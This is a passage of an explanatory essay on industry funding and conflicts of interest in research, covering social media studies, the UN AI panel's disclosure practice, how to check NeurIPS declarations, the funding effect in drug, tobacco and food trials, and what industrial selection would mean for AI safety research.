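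Authors left out all kinds of ties at similar rates, which suggests general carelessness more than an effort to hide the embarrassing ones. Researchers with ten years of company support disclosed it in about 58% of papers, roughly six points more than those with one year, but the difference could be due to chance. Disclosure also didn't clearly improve over time.

The ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the authors had one, but a paper counted as tied if even one of its authors did. Meta had links with 14% of authors, Google with 8%, Microsoft with 6% and X with 1%. To measure how long the support lasted, the team counted one "company-year" for each year a company funded or worked with an author. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33. The top tenth of authors, who were often the leading people in the field, had 79% of the total. An author with three or more of the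 295 papers probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

Leading researchers also decide what gets published. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a company tie. About 35% of the papers went through an editor whose tie was recent enough to declare, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Tied editors also handled work by their own current or recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the team found no untied editor who did this. Of the 82 peer reviewers whose names were public, about 30% had recent ties. The team estimated that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that the anonymous reviewers resembled the few who agreed to be named.

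Ties were also uneven across subjects. The team sorted the papers into five groups by the references they shared. Mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks had about the expected share of tied papers. Research on how misinformation spreads had more tied papers than expected, including many experiments on why people share false headlines, and research on how the platforms work had fewer than expected. This pattern would suit the companies, since it directs attention to their users and away from their products. The equivalent in AI safety might be plenty of research on how users trick a model and little on whether the company should have released it. But the companies may simply have supported people who already studied misinformation, and the team says it can't tell which came first.

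The imbalance also affected what people read. Papers on misinformation each earned about half as many citations as papers on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two groups had similar totals. Across all subjects, papers with industry ties got roughly twice as many citations and mentions in news stories and policy documents as the rest. Some of that difference could be because companies have data nobody else has.

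The main objection to the 49% figure is that it includes past collaboration, which was the most common kind of tie. Writing one paper with a Meta employee two years ago is a much weaker interest than a Meta salary, and many honest researchers wouldn't think of declaring it. Counting only funding and employment ties would almost certainly give a lower figure. The team also counted ties to any of the four companies, whether or not the paper was about that company's platform. Outsiders can't check the classifications, because the team withheld its data and code to avoid identifying individuals.

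But the search missed most unrestricted gifts, shares, consulting and board seats, because public records seldom show them. The team also disclosed its own ties, including Microsoft money and computing credits for a research centre where two of the four authors work.

Nobody appears to have done the same study for AI safety, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to the field. University researchers and company staff write AI papers together so routinely that counting every co-author would probably give a higher but less meaningful number. The standard declaration is unreliable in AI safety too, because NeurIPS and ACL depend on authors' honesty just as *Nature* does.

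### Company posts missing from an AI policy article

Policy articles often bypass journals. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. The article listed the researchers' university posts, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that it omitted the company affiliations of five of them. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had between them co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI rules might affect.

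In October 2024, the authors had added a note to the article saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. This was a small improvement, because readers still couldn't tell which authors had ties or to which companies. A legislator deciding how to regulate Meta would want to know that one of the authors was a Meta executive.

Casper and colleagues describe the ties as "conveniently hidden", which seems too strong. Several of the five are among the best-known people in AI, and anyone could have found their jobs with a minute's search. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which companies might not welcome, although it was vague about what regulators should do. But the central complaint is fair. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more evidence before governments acted. Readers of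 a similar request about AI therefore need to know whether any of the people making it would gain from delay, and five more lines under the authors' names would have been enough to disclose this.

### The UN's panel on AI

The United Nations faces this problem on a much larger scale with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes a yearly assessment of AI's risks and benefits for governments. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the UN's *FAQ*, they serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the selection process included a review of these declarations before nomination and, where necessary, agreed safeguards such as having a member stay out of a decision.

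The UN does not appear to have published the declarations, however. The panel's preliminary report, which came out in July 2026, contained none, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted. The report named the panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. (They were careful about their own interests. One of them had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it too has received money from Omidyar.)

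The UN's *Panel Members* openly lists people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Other members' ties are harder to find. Anna Korhonen's biography describes her as a Cambridge professor and the director of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, but doesn't mention the centre's research agreement with Google. A two-line biography wouldn't be expected to list grants, and Korhonen may well have declared the agreement to the UN, but outsiders can't find out whether she did.

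In September 2026, Ahmed reported that the panel had ties to OpenAI's and Anthropic's funders. The UN then acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel, but no other news organisation appears to have independently confirmed the ties Ahmed reported. If the ties exist, they run through donors and are less direct than a job at Meta. Published declarations would have let readers check the story.

The UN could have set stricter rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government. The European Union partly did this for the panel that advises on its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members can't be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their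 term. They also have to declare their interests. A ban like this deprives the panel of people who have seen how companies build the newest models.

The UN's arrangement is looser partly because governments disagreed. The resolution that set up the panel was vague because they couldn't agree on detailed principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and it did not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, the member states together decide the rules on conflicts of interest.

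Organizations handle declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to copy the most open of these approaches and add a conflicts committee that can make members stand aside. That is reasonable, since the panel itself warns in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then relies heavily on developers' evidence for what AI can do.

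Even a complete declaration goes to only one institution. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel, and was named in 2025 as an adviser to the Alignment Project, the British safety research fund that companies help to finance. The fund has since awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. Asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the advisers had no role in choosing individual grants. That is a real safeguard, but advisers might still have influenced what kind of research the fund would pay for. The government didn't answer the part of the question about which interests the advisers had declared. Kahl, who reports the exchange, makes no allegation against Bengio and says that each institution should consider an expert's other roles when they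 affect the job it is offering, and it would be sensible for readers to consider those roles too.

### How to check a declaration

Suppose a professor declares no competing interests in a paper submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026. The conference's disclosure period covers the three years before submission, so the declaration should include any competing interests the professor has had since May 2023.

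The quickest place to look is the professor's profile on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. NeurIPS requires authors to keep their public career history there up to date, including sabbaticals and consulting that takes up only a fifth of their time. Authors have some reason to comply, because NeurIPS may reject their papers without review if they neglect their profiles. If the profile lists a part-time job at Google in 2024 and the paper doesn't mention it, a reader could reasonably ask why. The profile covers jobs but not grants, credits or shares.

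A professor's CV is a better source for grants than public records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with the public records they had used for everyone else, and those records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Most of the missing years involved money from Meta or Google.

CVs have gaps too, and the professor decides what goes in them, so companies' lists of research awards and fellowships are a useful check, as are the acknowledgements in the professor's other papers from the same three years. Co-authors' affiliations show which organizations the professor's collaborators belong to.

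Suppose the search turns up a company grant that ended in 2022, a 2024 paper with a co-author from OpenAI, and free computing credits from Anthropic in 2025. The professor doesn't have to declare the grant to NeurIPS, because it ended too long ago. They also don't have to declare the co-authorship, as long as no money changed hands, because NeurIPS asks about financial relationships. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues would have counted it, so their total depends heavily on the definition they use.) The professor should have declared the computing credits, even if the experiments in the paper never used them, because NeurIPS asks researchers to disclose donated cloud services from any relevant company.

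It is only fair to ask the professor before drawing a conclusion, because researchers can share names and people listed on a grant don't always get any of the money. Jevin West, who co-wrote the social media study, was on the staff of a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received nothing from it, according to the paper's declaration. Someone searching grant records could easily have concluded that Meta funded him.

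Researchers could make their disclosures easier to check by writing more specific declarations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors replace the standard sentence with one that says they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment by any social media company. An AI safety group could say the same about AI companies and add gifts, shares, credits and special access to models. People sign the standard sentence out of habit, but they would have to think about a list. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Bak-Coleman told *Science* that journals should audit all the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke the rules.

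### What people do with a disclosure

Disclosure is meant to make readers trust a conflicted source a bit less, by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Students guessed how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they got advice from students who had examined them up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

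Advisers who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this interest, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to cancel the increase. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt that after a fair warning the guessers could look after themselves.

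The same three researchers found a similar effect in later experiments, published in 2011, but others haven't always found it. Ismayilov and Potters ran their own version and titled the paper *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could turn down the conflict of interest, and they were more likely to turn it down if they knew they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for strict disclosure rules, because a professor who expects to print "paid adviser to OpenAI" under every paper might decide that the fee isn't worth it.

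Experts aren't obviously better than students at discounting for disclosed conflicts of interest. In a trial at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) showed only some reviewers the authors' declarations and found no detectable difference in how the two groups rated the papers. Doctors in an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) did trust company-funded drug trials less than publicly funded ones, but they marked down the rigorous trials as well as the sloppy ones. If readers of AI safety research did the same, a group that took company money would get little credit for a careful method.

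Testing an AI model is very different from guessing the value of coins. The student advisers gave one number to a stranger, while a researcher has a reputation to lose and publishes a method that others can repeat. The kind of exaggeration Cain and colleagues found is therefore probably less of a danger in published research than in private advice to a minister, where nobody else checks the number.

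### A worked example of discounting

If the error rates are known, readers can calculate how much to discount a test result from a group with ties to the company. In a hypothetical set of 200 AI models, 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. An independent test passes 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. A test by a group with ties to the company passes 95% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones, perhaps because the group chose a more lenient threshold.

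| | Independent test | Company-tied test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 90 | 95 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 30 | 50 |
| Chance that a model is safe if it passes | 90 out of 120, or 75% | 95 out of 145, or about 66% |
| Safe models that fail | 10 | 5 |
| Unsafe models that fail | 70 | 50 |
| Chance that a model is unsafe if it fails | 70 out of 80, or about 88% | 50 out of 55, or about 91% |

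A pass from the tied group should still raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 66%. Discarding the study because of the disclosure would leave that confidence at 50%, which is a larger error in this case than ignoring the disclosure and raising it to 75%.

A fail from the tied group is a slightly stronger warning than a fail from the independent group, because the tied group rarely fails a safe model. This would not hold if the tied group failed 10 safe models instead of 5. Then 50 of the 60 models it failed, or about 83%, would be unsafe, and its fail would be a weaker warning than the independent group's.

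The company might also stop some bad results from being published. Suppose it blocks half of the tied group's fails, chosen at random, and none of its passes. The figure for a published pass stays at about 66%, because the passes haven't changed. But every tested model without a published result is now one that failed, so about 91% of those models are unsafe. A reader who knew that the group had tested a model but saw no result should be as worried as if the group had announced a fail. Few readers would know about the test, which is a good reason for groups to announce their tests before running them.

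In practice, a declaration names the company but doesn't give the 95% or the 50%. To estimate those figures, a reader needs to know how much company ties usually shift results, and most of the evidence on that comes from research on drugs, tobacco and food.

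## How funding changed findings on drugs, tobacco and food

Studies paid for by an interested party tend to reach conclusions that suit it more often than other studies do. On her website Food Politics, the nutrition scientist Marion Nestle credits the late Sheldon Krimsky with naming this the "funding effect". Medicine has the best measurements of it, because companies and public bodies often test the same drugs and most trial reports name their funders. The estimates range from no detectable effect to a very large one, partly because research teams made very different comparisons.

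### Drugs and medical devices

The most widely used figures come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated it in 2017. They gathered 75 papers that had each examined whether company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than studies with other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered at more than 8,000.

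| What the team compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that match the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence on sponsorship's effect as moderate for findings on whether products work, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be better or worse than others at reporting side effects.

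The last row is the most useful for an ordinary reader. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the data less often than in other studies, so someone who reads only the conclusion will get a more favorable impression than someone who checks the results.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still cites the review's figure for conclusions. Newer counts give mixed results. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). But *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* reports a benefit for 44% of 149 treatments in trials with industry money and 41% of 262 in trials without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Because drugs made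 up 77% of the treatments in the industry group and 44% in the other, the similar success rates are weak evidence that funding made no difference.

### Passive smoking

The most extreme result comes from tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Assessors who didn't know who wrote the reviews rated their quality. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

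Of the 31 reviews by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten (13%) of the other 75. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero put the odds ratio at 88.4 (95% interval 16.4 to 476.5). When the gap is large, an odds ratio makes it look bigger than percentages do. The odds here were 29 to 2 for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, but 94% is only about seven times 13%. The interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm. Even so, its lower end is far above anything in the Cochrane review.

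One reason may be that a review gives its author far more freedom than a drug trial does. The author decides which studies to include, which to criticise and how much doubt justifies withholding a verdict. Barnes and Bero couldn't show that tobacco money had changed anyone's mind, because companies could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and invited them to conferences.

### Drinks, meat and infant formula

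Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues examined whether studies' funding was associated with their conclusions about the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007). They found 206 articles from 1999 to 2003, of which 111 declared a funder. Two team members classified the conclusions without seeing the authors, journal or funding, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions.

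The main comparison reported in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) was between 24 articles funded only by industry and 52 with no industry funding. It excluded articles with mixed or undeclared funding. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding (95% interval 1.27 to 45.73). Among experiments that exposed people or samples of their tissue to a drink or one of its ingredients, none of the 16 industry-funded ones reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 independent ones.

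The direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size isn't, because the data are consistent with anything from a mild effect of 1.27 to an extreme one of 45. Lesser and colleagues also couldn't compare the quality of such different articles, so they couldn't say how the gap arose.

Newer work on meat also finds large differences between studies with and without industry involvement. Navid Teimouri and colleagues reviewed 500 studies of meat and health, 78 of which reported industry involvement. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 16.4 times higher in those 78 (interval 7.5 to 35.8), according to TABLE (2026), a site about food research. López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, looked only at clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and heart disease risk. They found an odds ratio of 3.75 for a favourable or neutral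 outcome (interval 1.62 to 8.67).

Infant formula is an exception. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of formula with added bacteria or fibres meant to help digestion. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and seven of 11 independent ones (64%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 11 independent trials, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

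### Whether the money causes the gap

All these studies compare research that companies chose to fund with research they didn't. If companies mostly pay to test products that already look promising, sponsored studies will have better results even if the funding doesn't bias them.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of exactly the same drugs. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that tested it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that others funded.

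Oostrom applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She measured how far each drug beat the placebo, or the weakest treatment in the trial if there was no placebo. The average margin was 0.35 standard deviations. When a drug's maker was involved in the trial, the margin was 0.17 standard deviations higher than in trials that compared the same drug with the same alternative without the maker's involvement. The drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to have the best result in its trial.

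As suspected, companies tested more effective drugs, and they also chose weaker drugs to compare them with. But the gap remained when Oostrom held both choices fixed. Sponsored trials also tended to come earlier in a drug's life, when results can be unusually good by luck. Adjusting for the drug's age lowered the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.14. The effect was clear for antidepressants, but there were too few antipsychotic trials to tell.

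#### Well-run trials with favourable results

Defenders of company research can also point to Cochrane's own findings on trial quality. Sponsored trials were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

This is good evidence against sloppiness or widespread fraud as the explanation. It's much weaker evidence against a funding effect, because a quality checklist measures how well a trial answered its question. A company can run a flawless trial against a rival drug that it expects to beat, and a checklist can't cover trials that the company never published. In food research, industry-tied studies may be of lower quality. Teimouri's team gave industry-tied meat studies an average quality score of 61%, against 80% for the others, according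 to Sentient Media, but judged the gap too small to explain why their conclusions differed.

#### Smaller estimates from closer comparisons

The most serious challenge comes from a study Lundh co-wrote. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared trials with and without company funding within the same meta-analysis, a pooled set of trials on one medical question. It covered 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. A ratio below 1 would mean company-funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the difference was not statistically significant.

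The researchers had planned in advance to analyze two kinds of studies separately. Studies that looked only at whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration. Studies that looked at whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial gave a ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.97. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, trials with a high risk of company influence would on average report a cut of about 30%, because 0.80 times 0.88 is 0.70.

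A larger project by many of the same people may settle the matter. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, uses a database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary ratio, based on about a fifth of the data, was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. That would be a real but modest exaggeration. Over a third of the trials didn't report who funded them, which could hide some of the effect.

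Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that scientists should give up the idea of funding bias altogether. In his view, nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown that industry money produces a systematic error in results, and it's wrong to stigmatise research because of its source. This is a reasonable defence of an individual trial, which may be accurate whoever paid for it. It works less well for a whole literature, because a company that runs ten accurate trials can still mislead doctors by publishing only the three with the most favourable results.

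Several studies of single specialties found no link between industry ties and trial results. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports no link between conflicts and pro-funder results in 178 hand surgery trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports almost no difference between heart trials with and without industry money (a ratio of 1.01), although only 12% of the trials had none, which made the comparison group small. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found a link and six didn't.

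The gap in conclusions between company-funded and other studies appears in drug, tobacco and most food research, and it is hard to explain away. The gap in the measured effect of a given treatment is probably modest on average, but larger for some kinds of drug and when the funder is involved in the trial. Readers can therefore judge a study better if they know what the company was allowed to do, not just that it paid.

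### How a literature becomes slanted

#### Unpublished results

If a company runs four trials of a drug that barely works, one or two will look better than the rest by chance. If the company publishes only those, their average will overstate the drug's effect, even though each result is reported accurately.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared published trials with the results that American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published or not. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials (51%) positive, and the companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and reported only three as not positive. A doctor reading the journals would have seen 48 apparent successes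 in 51 trials, or 94%.

Oostrom thinks this explains most of the gap she found. Adding the results she had from 77 unpublished trials reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%. But her data included results for only about one in four (23%) of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each of the 77 represented four similar unpublished trials, the effect would fall by about 90%. This estimate is rough and relies on strong assumptions. Still, the differences in dose, length and patients that she could measure explained only about 4% of the effect, though that figure is also very uncertain.

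From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect shrank afterwards, and it was smaller among registered trials. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

#### Design bias

Researchers can also make one result more likely before they collect any data, through their choice of question, measure, sample or threshold. This is called design bias, and it can happen without bad faith.

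The tobacco industry's 16 Cities Study measured how much smoke non-smokers breathed at home and at work. The industry used it to argue that workplace smoking bans were unnecessary because exposure was lower at work. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, examined internal company documents and found that the industry had set out to produce data of this kind. The workplace average was low largely because the study's definition of a "smoking workplace" included offices that confined smoking to special areas and offices where nobody saw any smoking. This made the comparison with homes misleading, even if every measurement was accurate.

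The choice of comparison food also mattered in the red meat trials, since a trial that replaces beef with chicken does not test the effect of replacing it with beans. López-Moreno and colleagues warn that industry-funded trials that compared red meat with other animal protein may underestimate the benefit of eating less red meat.

The choice of patients can matter just as much. Oostrom recounts that a 1996 review without company funding found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't expect it to help them. Both findings could be right, but a headline saying that St John's wort doesn't work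 is much better for Pfizer than one that limits the claim to severe cases.

#### Research that points to other causes

A company can also leave its product out of the research and pay for studies of something else that might cause the same harm. In 1954 the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee on the advice of John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and the aim was to create doubt about the link between smoking and disease. Tobacco companies later paid Hans Selye, the scientist who popularised the idea of stress, and his work helped them blame heart disease on stress.

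Some of this research was good. Stress, heredity and diet do affect disease, and scientists who studied them could publish whatever they found. The tobacco companies gained because each new cause made smoking look like one of many possible causes, and because research on stress took up years that scientists could have spent studying cigarettes. A reader would have to look at which questions were being studied across the whole field and who was funding each, because checking individual papers would not reveal the problem.

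A similar case involving sugar shows how hard it is to prove intent. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported in 2016 that a sugar industry group had paid Harvard researchers for a review, published in 1967, that played down sugar's role in heart disease and emphasized fat and cholesterol. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer objected in 2018 that many scientists at the time suspected fat, and that the Harvard researchers had suspected it before the industry paid them. Both accounts may be right, because an industry can fund scientists who already agree with it and has little reason to bribe them.

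#### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this process industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes. The paper's main example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In the late 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat often came before a fatal heart attack, and many hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse. His group wanted to treat only high-risk patients and judge the drugs by how many people died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and measured whether they reduced irregular beats. This took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

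Drug companies funded researchers who were enthusiastic about drugs for irregular heartbeats. The companies also organised a conference on how the FDA should judge these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with industry funding published more, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and by the mid-1980s even scientists without it were counting irregular beats. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

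Researchers finally counted deaths in a large trial. In its 1989 report, 7.7% of patients given one of two such drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

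Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which no researcher could be corrupted, to test whether selection alone could mislead it. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. A company sells the worse one, which succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the other. Each researcher tests whichever treatment looks better to them, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, and some make the company's treatment look better than it is.

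In the simulation, the company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors its product by more than a set amount. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most often one who runs many trials. The more funding the company provided, the less likely the group was to settle on the better treatment. This selection couldn't start if everyone used the same method. But a wide enough spread of methods could mislead the group even without a company, so industry money worsened an existing weakness in the simulated field.

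A simpler example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Of 100 AI safety researchers, 50 use a strict method and find a serious flaw in 60% of their studies, while 50 use a lenient method and find one in 20%. Each does one study a year. A company then pays each researcher who uses the lenient method to do a second study. Two new generations of researchers later replace the old one in turn, and each divides between the methods in proportion to the number of studies already published using them.

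| Stage | Strict researchers | Lenient researchers | Studies a year | Studies that report a flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Company doubles the lenient group's output | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| First new generation | 33 | 67 | 167 | 47 | 28% |
| Second new generation | 20 | 80 | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Nobody has altered a result or changed their mind. At first the number of studies that report a flaw rises from 40 to 50, so the company could truthfully say that its money had paid for more critical research. Their share falls because the money also paid for many more reassuring studies.

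The example leaves open which method is right. If the strict method raises many false alarms, the company's money might improve the field. But the company chose what to fund based on results, so any improvement would be accidental.

Public money can make the problem worse. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers gave extra help to those whom industry had already made productive. Suppose, in the second row of the table, a public funder pays for one more study by anyone who published at least two last year. Every grant goes to a lenient researcher, and the share of studies that report a flaw drops from 33% to 30%. If the funder instead ignores company-paid studies and pays every researcher for one more study, the share rises to 36%. This second policy costs twice as much, but the funder could stay within the original budget by funding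 a random half of the researchers and still raise the share.

Real newcomers don't choose a method only because it's common, so selection is probably slower than in the table. Heart researchers also eventually corrected their mistake, because they could all agree that a drug had failed if it killed more patients than a placebo did.

### How AI safety research compares

AI safety research meets the conditions for industrial selection. Researchers disagree about methods, universities reward people who publish a lot, and companies can give money and access to researchers whose methods they like.

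AI safety research has no measure comparable to death counts that could settle which threshold for an unsafe model is right. Antidepressant researchers at least share a few rating scales, which let Oostrom combine hundreds of trials. A drug also stays the same molecule for decades, while a company may replace an AI model within months, before independent groups have finished testing it.

AI safety also has less complete records than medicine. Turner and colleagues found the missing trials because the FDA had a file on each one, but no comparable archive covers every test that AI companies and universities have run. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, researchers should state the funder's exact role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Answers to the NeurIPS funding questions identify who gave support, but not who chose the threshold.

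The direction of a funding effect is also harder to predict in AI safety research than in drug research. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company usually wants its model to look safe, but it may also gain from a finding that models are powerful and dangerous, if that leads to rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lesser and colleagues could easily sort articles on milk into favourable and unfavourable, but researchers would disagree about how to classify nearly every AI safety paper.

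Outsiders can repeat many AI safety tests more easily than drug trials. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35m, which few outsiders can afford, but anyone with a modest budget can rerun many AI tests on a public model with a stricter threshold. This makes it harder for a company to dominate the evidence by paying for more of it. That advantage disappears when a test requires access to an unreleased model or to a model's internal workings. The closest match to Oostrom's comparison would have company-funded and independent groups test the same version of a model, define failure in advance and publish every result.

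## What studies of AI and social media research show

Most studies of company influence on AI research measure how many researchers have company ties, what they work on and how often others cite them. Influence on conclusions is harder to study, because researchers first have to decide what counts as a favourable conclusion about an AI model. The best-documented case that bears on conclusions is the research that Meta and a group of academics did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

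### How common company ties are

Around 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the web pages and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for any grant or award the professors had ever received from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

| Professors | Total | Had company funding | Share of those who disclosed enough to classify | Share of all |
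|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| With a recent paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The 52% figure excludes 118 professors whose pages had too little information about their funding. The true share would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all had. It is probably below 52%, because professors who receive awards tend to list them. Counting past jobs and student fellowships as well raises the share from 52% to 84% (125 of 148 professors).

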